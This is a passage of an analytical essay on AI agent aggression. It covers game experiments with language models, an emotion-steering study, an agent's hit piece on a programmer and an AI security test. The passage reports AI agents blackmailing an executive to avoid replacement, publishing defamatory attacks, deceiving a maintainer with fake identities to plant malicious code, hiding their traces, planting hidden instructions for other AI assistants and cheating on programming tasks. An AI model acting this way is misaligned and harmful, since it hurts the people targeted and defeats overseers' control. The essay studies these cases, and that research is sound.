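Removing a rival is most valuable when resources are scarce, so this aggression rose when it was more rewarding. But the experiment doesn't separate greed from fear, because most of the situations that set the agents' individual interests against their shared interest were Prisoner's Dilemmas, where either motive can lead to an attack.

### Games that end at the first attack

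Chupilkin tested language models in a game with the same order of payoffs. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing without seeing the others' choices. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent were attacking while the other did nothing, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. The prompt gave this order but no numbers. The game ended after any period with an attack, or after ten periods of peace.

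In the basic game, two agents played without knowing how many periods there would be. One variant added a third agent, in another the agents knew there would be exactly ten periods, and in another they could send each other public messages. Chupilkin ran each version 20 times with each of four models, 320 games in all. The table shows how many ended in war, meaning that at least one agent attacked.

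| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before the agents had any history with each other, so those attacks can't have been retaliation. The game can't show whether the agents would retaliate, because an agent never gets another move after it is attacked.

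The version in which agents knew when the game would end gives the clearest evidence that payoffs matter. All the games had the same ten-period limit, so only the agents' knowledge of it changed. An agent that knows the tenth period is the last can reason backwards from it and conclude that peace isn't worth keeping even in the first. All 80 games in this version ended in war, 60 of them in the first period.

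Sonnet went from no wars to war in every game. Nobody had provoked it, but peace no longer offered any future benefit. Fear may also have contributed, since an agent that reasons this way will also expect the other agent to attack.

Individual agents attacked more often in the three-agent game (149 of 240, or 62%) than in the basic game (79 of 160, or 49%). Adding a third agent would produce more wars even without this increase, because a single attack is enough to start one. The increase is consistent with fear, since each agent had two others to worry about, but three-way peace may also have seemed less likely to last and so less worth protecting.

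Messages reduced the number of wars, which Chupilkin attributes to agents reassuring each other and building trust. The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. Agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent, and almost all the wars began in the first period, with or without messages. First-period wars fell from 51 to 33, which accounts for the entire reduction, so the messages made a difference before any agent had read one.

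Perhaps the agents were less afraid because they expected more restraint from an opponent they could talk to. Or perhaps writing a friendly message made an agent more likely to act in keeping with it. An experiment that delivered the messages before the first choice could test what reassurance adds.

Some GPT-5 agents proposed a rule in their messages that neither side would attack without announcing it a period in advance. The rule was meant to solve the commitment problem, but nothing could make either agent keep to it. The rate of war in GPT-5's games fell only from 95% to 90%.

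It is hard to say how much of the violence in the basic game came from greed and how much from fear. In a single period, attacking is better whatever the other agent does. But an attack ends the game, so an agent that expects many peaceful periods may prefer to wait. If a peaceful period is worth 3 and attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 4, two periods of peace are worth more than an attack. For an agent that thinks this far ahead, the main reason to attack is fear that the other will attack first.

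To separate the two motives, a game could make attacking a peaceful opponent worth less than a single period of peace, as in the button-pressing experiments with people. Any remaining attacks would be more likely to come from fear.

### How often did the agents give fear as a reason?

The agents wrote down their private reasons before each move, and Chupilkin sorted these entries by key phrases. In 50.8% of entries from the basic game, the agents mainly argued for cooperating because the game might last a long time. Another 27.9% were about precaution or pre-emption, 5.1% about trust or signalling, and 1.2% about working backwards from the last period. Most of the rest were unclear.

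The agents' reasons changed with the rules. Precaution and pre-emption rose to 34.4% when there were three agents, working backwards from the end rose to 27.3% when the end was known, and trust and signalling rose to 14.0% when agents could send messages.

These percentages don't measure how many attackers were afraid. Each agent wrote one entry per period, so a game with ten peaceful periods produced 20 entries and a game with war in the first period produced only two. The basic game produced about 666 entries, and 560 of them came from the 28 games that stayed peaceful.

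About 186 of the 666 entries were about precaution or pre-emption, but the games that ended in war produced only 106 entries in total. At least 80 of the precautionary entries must therefore have come from games in which nobody attacked, which shows that an agent can worry about the worst outcome without attacking. To find out what attackers said, a researcher would have to count only the entries written just before an attack.

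Even those entries might not identify a single motive. One GPT-5 agent reasoned that attacking would bring the best outcome if the others were peaceful and avoid the worst if they weren't. This argument combines greed and fear, and it correctly describes the payoffs in a single period.

### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing how agents respond to provocation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Each side saw the other's announcement and action only after making its own choice.

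News coverage of the experiment uses the 95% figure for two different things. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to signalling, such as putting nuclear forces on alert. But the release also quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and aimed at military targets, were used in 95% of games.

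Payne's paper gives 95% both for games in which both sides signalled and for games with tactical nuclear use. Each figure is consistent with 20 of the 21 games, and both sides did signal in 20. The figure for tactical use seems to count games in which at least one side reached a certain level of escalation. However, two of the options above that level are only threats to launch a strategic strike. A side could therefore count as having used nuclear weapons when it had only threatened to, so the true share of games with nuclear use may be lower than 95%.

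In a shorter account, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that tactical weapons were used in almost all games. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into it.

These accidents were part of the design. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. The other side just saw a harsher action than the one announced, which is close to an ambiguous provocation, like spilt milk or a bump in a queue.

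Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in total. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the simulation prompted the models to consider doing so. Some tried to take advantage of the confusion. In a game against itself, Gemini wrote that an accident had probably made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and that it would use this impression to keep the territory it had gained.

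Payne reports that opponents treated accidents as deliberate aggression. He compares this to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. Treating accidents this way would be a machine version of hostile attribution bias.

But the opponents may not have been biased, because the simulation gave them a lot of evidence of hostility. When a side's action went far beyond what it had announced, the simulation added the action to a list labeled as deceptions, which it kept showing to the opponent. Accidents could end up on the list too, so an opponent that took one for a deception was repeating the simulation's label.

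Opponents were also often right. Both of Payne's examples of the error are about Claude, whose actions usually matched its announcements when the stakes were low. At higher levels of escalation, its actions went further than its announcements 60 to 70% of the time, often as a deliberate strategy. Fearon's theory predicts this kind of misrepresentation.

Suppose an opponent deliberately exceeds its announcements on 60% of turns and has a 10% chance of exceeding them by accident on each of the others. Accidents account for .04 ÷ .64, or about 6%, of the times it exceeds them. If it deliberately exceeds its announcements on only 10% of turns, accidents account for .09 ÷ .19, or about 47%. Assuming that each excess is hostile would be sensible against the first opponent but wrong about half the time against the second.

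In one of Payne's examples, Gemini complains that Claude exceeded its stated intent in four of the last five turns. Even if every turn had a 15% chance of an accident, four or more in five turns would happen only about once in 450 times. At least some of the escalation was almost certainly deliberate, so Gemini had good reason to be suspicious, even if it was wrong about one turn.

Since the models never disclosed their accidents, the crises can't show how an opponent would have responded if it had known. A better test would be to tell some opponents that an escalation was an accident and not tell others. If the informed opponents retaliated less even though their payoffs were the same, their behavior would resemble that of people who lost points to a dice roll rather than to another player.

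### Why the models kept escalating

Opponents rarely backed down when a model escalated. After nuclear-level actions, they de-escalated only about a quarter of the time. No model used any of the eight actions that meant giving something up, from a symbolic concession to surrender, in any of the 21 games.

The rules rewarded escalation, so this behavior need not reflect anger. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that responded mildly to a nuclear strike would lose territory, so even a calculating player with no interest in revenge would have reason to escalate.

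GPT-5.2's behaviour changed sharply when there was a deadline:

| GPT-5.2's results | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |

In one game, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win all of a disputed mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that it would have no later chance to recover, then launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Without a deadline, it could have held back and tried to recover later, but on the last turn holding back meant certain defeat. The strike fits a response to payoffs better than one to a new provocation.

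Opponents had often seen GPT-5.2 threaten stronger action than it took, and some dismissed its last warnings as bluffs. Gemini made this mistake in two games, just before GPT-5.2 escalated drastically. These were the two games in which accidents led to full-scale nuclear war. Fearon's idea of private information about resolve helps explain the misjudgement, since Gemini couldn't observe how far GPT-5.2 would go when it was about to lose.

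The two sets of games differed in more than the deadline. In one scenario with a deadline, the briefing said the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that the side to strike first would probably survive. This gave the models a strong reason to be afraid as well as limited time to act.

The models responded differently to that briefing. By the fourth turn of its game against GPT-5.2, Gemini had chosen full-scale nuclear war, arguing that its chance to pre-empt an attack was disappearing. Claude, playing against Gemini, noted that the intelligence was uncertain and held back at first. We would expect this difference if fear depends on how likely an attack seems, but the two models had different opponents, and we have only one game for each.

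### Retaliation in repeated games

Games that continue after a harmful act are better for studying retaliation. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, a player could cooperate or defect, meaning try to gain at the other's expense. GPT-4's opponent, a simple program, defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after that defection.

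When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in the third round. The earlier harm was the same, but GPT-4 now had a reason to think it was unintended. GPT-4 seemed to respond to perceived intent, as people do.

Another version of the game makes this less convincing. The researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and cooperate from then on. GPT-4 still defected in every round, which looks more like exploitation than a grudge.

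Payoffs might explain both results. It is safe to exploit a player who will cooperate whatever you do, but a player who makes occasional mistakes may still retaliate. The hint about mistakes could also have led GPT-4 to repeat the common advice that players in such games should forgive occasional errors. To isolate the effect of intent, the researchers would have to keep GPT-4's expectations about later rounds the same and change only the explanation for the first defection.

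Payne and Alloui-Cros (*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, 2025) collected nearly 32,000 choices from tournaments of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which language models played one another and a range of simple programs. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round. The table shows how often each model cooperated in the round after it had cooperated and its opponent had defected.

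| Tournament | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending after each round | 15.5% | 3.4% | – |
| 25% chance of ending | 18.5% | 1.7% | – |
| 10% chance, with a random player always present | 23.4% | 11.0% | – |
| 10% chance, mostly language models | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

In these four tournaments, all the models cooperated at least 98% of the time after a round in which both sides had cooperated. They responded to being exploited, and Gemini almost always retaliated. But Tit for Tat, a program that copies the other player's last move, also retaliates, and it has no feelings and doesn't represent anyone's intentions. Since punishing a defection can discourage the next one, retaliation by a language model isn't evidence of anything like anger.

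Gemini also defected without provocation more often when further rounds were less likely. It cooperated in 85% of rounds when each round had a 10% chance of being the last, but in only 2% when that chance was 75%. GPT-4o mini did the reverse and cooperated in 96% of rounds in the shorter matches, where other players exploited it until no copies were left in the tournament. A payoff that strongly influences one model may therefore not have that effect on another.

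Both models forgave more often when the tournament always included a player that chose at random. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini learned to forgive random defections, which would mean that it took intent into account. But the models could see only the history of their current match, so they had no way to learn that the tournament was noisier. They may have forgiven more often because they faced a different mix of opponents, or by chance, since each tournament ran only once.

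Language models sometimes harm others for no obvious reason. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) studied a game like Fehr and Gächter's, with a common pool and punishment. People sometimes punish generous contributors, which can be retaliation for punishment they received earlier. The models also punished generous contributors, but those that did so most were already doing it in the first round, before anyone had punished them.

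Punishment didn't seem to benefit the models by improving cooperation. Among people, the option to punish raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, while among the models it lowered them slightly. The models seem to have punished whoever stood out most. This behaviour fits neither reactive nor proactive aggression, because it isn't a response to provocation or an obvious attempt to gain something.

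Researchers can learn more about motives by varying how the opponent behaves. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against four programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random and one plays Tit for Tat.

Tit for Tat and the program that always cooperates never defect first. If a model keeps exploiting the program that always cooperates but stops exploiting Tit for Tat once Tit for Tat defects in return, the model is responding to consequences. A model that defects only after its opponent does may be retaliating or protecting itself. The researchers would then have to vary the apparent reason for the opponent's defection to find out whether intent matters.

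### Do the stated reasons cause the choices?

Language models explain themselves far more than people do in most experiments. Payne's three models wrote about 780,000 words during the nuclear crises. But we can't simply read off from what a model writes whether it attacked out of greed, fear or anger.

Payne tried to make the explanations informative by dividing each turn into steps. A model first assessed the situation, then predicted its opponent's next action, then chose its own. The simulation passed the text from each step to the next, so the reasons were written before the choice and could influence it.

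Some evidence suggests that text like this can change what a model does. Akata and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in a game where two players do best by choosing the same option but prefer different ones. GPT-4 coordinated better when asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. This shows that making a prediction can affect a model's choice, but it doesn't show that a model's stated reason for an attack is the real one.

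The models' choices also sometimes did not match their explanations. In crises without a deadline, GPT-5.2 accurately described how its position was getting worse but did little about it. In the repeated games, GPT-4o mini noted that there was a 75% chance of the match ending, but cooperated anyway to build trust for future rounds.

Some of the stated motives may come from the role the model was playing. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. Models playing that leader wrote that their reputation for unpredictability would keep the other side uncertain. An angry or boastful explanation from such a leader could be the model acting the part. But the role doesn't explain everything, because Payne had each model play both leaders and found that the differences between models remained.

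Chupilkin treats the logs in his experiment as text that a model generates under instructions, not as a direct view of its thinking. He still finds them useful because they change with the rules of the game. For example, agents wrote about working backwards from the last period mainly when they knew which period was last. But a rule change could affect both the explanations and the attacks without one causing the other.

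Researchers could test whether a model attacks out of fear by changing its prediction of what its opponent will do. Payne's simulation already passes this prediction on to the step where the model chooses an action. If a model predicted a nuclear strike and then attacked, a researcher could rerun the turn with a prediction of restraint and everything else unchanged. If the model then held back, the original prediction probably helped to cause the attack, as it would if the model had acted out of fear. If it attacked anyway, its talk of self-defence would be a poor guide to why it attacked.

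## Can an AI agent retaliate as an angry person does?

An AI agent can behave much like an angry person, but nobody has shown that one retaliates because it thinks someone harmed it on purpose. The AI company Anthropic found an internal pattern linked to anger in one of its language models, and strengthening it changed how the model treated a fictional executive it could blackmail. In February 2026, an agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had turned down its code. In July 2026, another agent tried to trick a programmer into accepting malicious code, apparently just to complete a task. The targets in all three cases were humans rather than other AI agents.

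When people judge that a harm was deliberate, anger makes them want to hurt whoever did it, even if they lose something by doing so. Software could respond in the same way without feeling anything. It would need an internal state that becomes stronger when a harm seems deliberate than when it seems accidental, and that makes the agent retaliate even when it gains nothing. Language models have retaliated in repeated games, but this doesn't show that they have such a state, because retaliating could also have been a way to score more points.

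### Emotion patterns in a language model

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a search for such states inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works, and the researchers recorded the pattern of numbers characteristic of each emotion.

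The patterns respond to more than emotional language. In one test, a user tells the model they have taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice. The researchers changed only the size of the dose. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" pattern measured just before the model's reply became stronger and the "calm" pattern became weaker.

The "angry" pattern can also become active when the model is speaking for itself. This happened when a user asked for help keeping young, lower-income people hooked on a product they already spent a lot on. But the user had done nothing to the model, so this is closer to indignation on other people's behalf than to retaliation.

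The patterns also seem to be short-lived. They mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. If the model writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and they may switch back to the assistant's when the story ends. A person can stay angry by brooding over an insult, but a model would probably have to read about the insult again, for example in the earlier conversation or its own notes.

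### What strengthening "anger" did

Anthropic tested whether the patterns affect behaviour in a blackmail scenario. The model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios, but the released version rarely does.

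Alex's blackmail looks proactive because it was a means of staying in service, but Alex was also defending itself against a threat. The "desperate" pattern stood out, peaking as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided to blackmail the executive. If any human emotion describes the ordinary runs, it is closer to fear than to anger.

To test whether the patterns helped cause the blackmail, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model worked, a technique called steering. Strengthening "desperate" made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it less common. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if it had removed some hesitation.

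Moderately strengthening anger in the model increased blackmail. When the researchers strengthened it a lot, the model told the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten the executive with.

An invented example shows why this looks like a change of motive. Suppose staying in service is worth 10 to Alex and a threat has a 60% chance of working, so the threat is worth 6. Once everyone knows about the affair, the executive has no reason to give in, so exposing it is worth nothing to Alex unless hurting the executive has some value in itself. If that value is more than 6, exposure becomes the better choice. A moderate dose of "anger" made the model more willing to use harm to achieve something else, but a large dose made it act as though its goal were to cause harm.

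That would be a shift from proactive to reactive aggression within a single model, but there are other explanations. Exposing the affair could still have served Alex's goal, because the executive might have lost their job and the replacement might have been delayed. Heavy steering may also disrupt a model's planning in general, so that it reveals a secret it would otherwise have used as leverage.

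Researchers can check whether steering is simply disrupting the model by steering just as hard in a random direction. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports such a test in a similar scenario. Strong steering towards calm eliminated blackmail and left most of the model's output coherent, whereas random steering of the same strength wrecked the output. The post gives about 80% odds that the steering effect is real, but only about 50% that its interpretation is right. It also describes three promising results that disappeared after control tests.

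A bigger gap is that the researchers strengthened the model's "angry" pattern directly instead of provoking the model, so the experiment shows what the pattern does but not what triggers it. The painkiller test suggests a way to find out. Researchers could tell a model that a colleague had deleted its work, and change only whether the deletion was accidental or deliberate. If the "angry" pattern were stronger after the deliberate deletion, and weakening the pattern made the model retaliate less for the same payoffs, the model would have something that functions like anger.

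### Why this isn't evidence of feeling

Even that result wouldn't show that the model felt angry. Anthropic calls the patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour in some of the ways emotions do, and says that its findings don't show whether language models feel anything.

These patterns call for caution, partly because the model also uses them for other people's emotions. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" pattern first became active when the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet, and only later as the model wrote Alex's response. A model that learns to predict human writing needs some way to represent desperation, since desperate people write differently from contented ones. A novelist can represent a character's fury without being furious, so an active pattern shows only that the model is representing the emotion.

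Steering shows that these representations affect what the model does, but not that the model feels anything. A low temperature reading makes a thermostat turn on the heating, but that doesn't show that the thermostat feels cold. The experiments don't show that language models lack feelings either, because the results could have been the same whether or not the models had them.

What a model writes is also a poor guide to its internal patterns. Anthropic gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Weakening the "calm" pattern led to more cheating and to outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes still read as composed and methodical. An agent can therefore write calmly while a strong emotion pattern is active, and it may also write angrily without one. This is a problem when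 there is little evidence besides the agent's writing.

### An agent's attack on a programmer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing graphs. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database republished, he describes what happened after he rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. AI tools had flooded matplotlib with poor contributions, so the project required a human to take part in each one and show that they understood the changes. The agent offered a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine.

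The agent responded on the project's page by linking to a blog post about him, with the comment "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

According to the agent's post, Shambaugh felt threatened by an AI that could do his work, so he "lashed out" to protect his "little fiefdom". The agent called him insecure and accused him of prejudice. Shambaugh says it also combed through his past contributions to make him look like a hypocrite, searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as facts. In a second post, the agent listed fighting back among the lessons it had learned. It later apologised.

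Those accusations resemble hostile attribution, but the refusal wasn't an ambiguous provocation like spilt milk. The agent was right that Shambaugh had turned the code down on purpose and because it came from an AI agent. It went beyond the evidence when it decided that he had acted out of fear and prejudice, since a busy volunteer applying a rule would have done the same.

Six days after the attack, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their statement on his blog, The Shamblog. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They said they supervised the agent very little, and that when it reported comments on its code, they usually told it to respond without asking them.

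In a statement, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They also wrote that they did tell the agent what to say, but judging by the surrounding lines, they seem to have left out a "not". After the attack drew criticism, they told the agent to act more professionally.

The operator also released the text file that set the agent's personality. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, to push back against bullying by humans or AI, and not to stand down when right. It also includes a rule against being an asshole. None of this is an order to attack anyone, but an agent following it could easily mistake a routine refusal for bullying.

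The agent could edit this file itself, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared. The combative personality could therefore have come from the operator, from the agent's own edits or from both.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The agent's public activity, recorded on The Shamblog, continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could have sent it an instruction at any point. Willison notes that it would be easy to prompt an agent to do something like this.

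There are no public logs of what the agent read or how it reasoned before the attack. The operator switched between models from several companies, so we don't know which one wrote the post. Researchers therefore can't rerun the episode or look inside the model for a pattern associated with anger.

### Retaliation, pressure or imitation?

If the agent did act on its own, the attack could have been retaliation, since it came soon after the refusal and targeted the person responsible. On this reading, the goal of the attack was to harm Shambaugh's reputation, and the agent's later advice to fight back is consistent with that.

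Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. The agent did post a link to its attack on the page where he had rejected the code, along with a demand to judge the code on its merits. If he is right, the attack was proactive, because it was meant to get the code accepted by damaging his reputation. The post might also have made other programmers more reluctant to refuse the agent's work, in the same way that a reputation for anger can protect a person.

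A third explanation is that the agent was imitating human quarrels. Programmers often argue online about who gets to contribute to a project, and these arguments commonly include accusations of gatekeeping. A model that has learned from such text may write an indignant post because a rejected contributor might do the same. The personality file would have made this more likely by giving the agent a character who doesn't back down.

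The apology doesn't show whether the agent retaliated as an angry person does. An angry person may regret an outburst, but a calculating one may also apologize when a tactic has backfired, and a public apology is a familiar ending to an online quarrel. Shambaugh says the agent made no other attacks of this kind, although it kept submitting code to other projects.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example of how misleading an agent's behaviour can be. Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers slipped fake defamatory material about Anthropic into the real ones. The model had treated the material as an attempt to hijack it, and had learned in training to ignore such attempts, but its behaviour looked like deception to protect the company.

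Researchers could test the explanations on another agent by changing what it is told about the refusal. They could tell some copies that a program had closed the request automatically, and others that nobody could reverse the decision.

| Main reason for the attack | A program closed the request automatically | Nobody can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Attack less likely | Attack still likely |
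| Pressure | Attack still likely if a person can overrule the program | Attack less likely |
| Copying the wording of angry posts | Attack still likely | Attack still likely |

The last row covers only shallow imitation. A model could also learn, from human writing, when people get angry and what calms them down. It would then attack less after finding out that nobody had singled it out, as an angry person might. This model would pass the test for retaliation even though it had learned the whole pattern by imitation.

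We therefore can't tell whether aggression is reactive or proactive just from the fact that it was learned by imitation. A child who learned to shove from an older brother, for example, can still shove in anger.

Shambaugh argues that it doesn't matter whether these agents are only playing characters, just as it doesn't matter whether a man who breaks into your house is a career criminal or just trying out the lifestyle. The damage is the same either way, but the difference may matter for prevention. Rewriting the personality file might be enough to stop an agent that is acting out a combative role, but it might do less to stop one that attacks because attacking works.

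### Deceiving a maintainer to complete a task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found a clearer case of harm as a means to a goal. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. To see what the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

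In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Nobody had provoked the agent. AISI concludes that it did this to complete its assigned task, which fits proactive aggression. In several runs, a setup mistake led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, which would have made breaking them look more worthwhile. But in other runs the agent had what it needed for the intended solution and still broke the rules, so a lack of alternatives can't fully explain its behavior.

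Mythos 5 and MJ Rathbun each faced a maintainer who could keep their code out of a project. When someone publicly challenged Mythos 5's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. MJ Rathbun instead made the dispute as public as it could and attacked the maintainer by name. Hiding makes sense for an agent that still wants its code accepted, while an angry person usually wants the person who provoked them to know who is retaliating. But the two agents also had different instructions, and only MJ Rathbun is known to have had a file encouraging it to push back.

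Mythos 5 often described its human targets as simulated characters in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this by recreating the situation in simulations that could not affect anyone. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets weren't real, and frequently didn't consider possible harm at all. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, it said an attack would harm real people. Other models behaved similarly, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

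Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as motivated reasoning, in which the model wrongly concludes that its way of completing the task is acceptable. The model somewhat resembles the callous adolescents who expected their victims to suffer but cared less about it than others did. But it may not have used its knowledge about harm during the task. The researchers suggest that its safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Either way, the model carried out the attack even though it was able to recognise the harm.

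Agents in AISI's test treated other AI systems as possible tools or partners, not as enemies. As another way to reach their goal, agents tried to plant hidden instructions that other people's AI coding assistants might follow. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.
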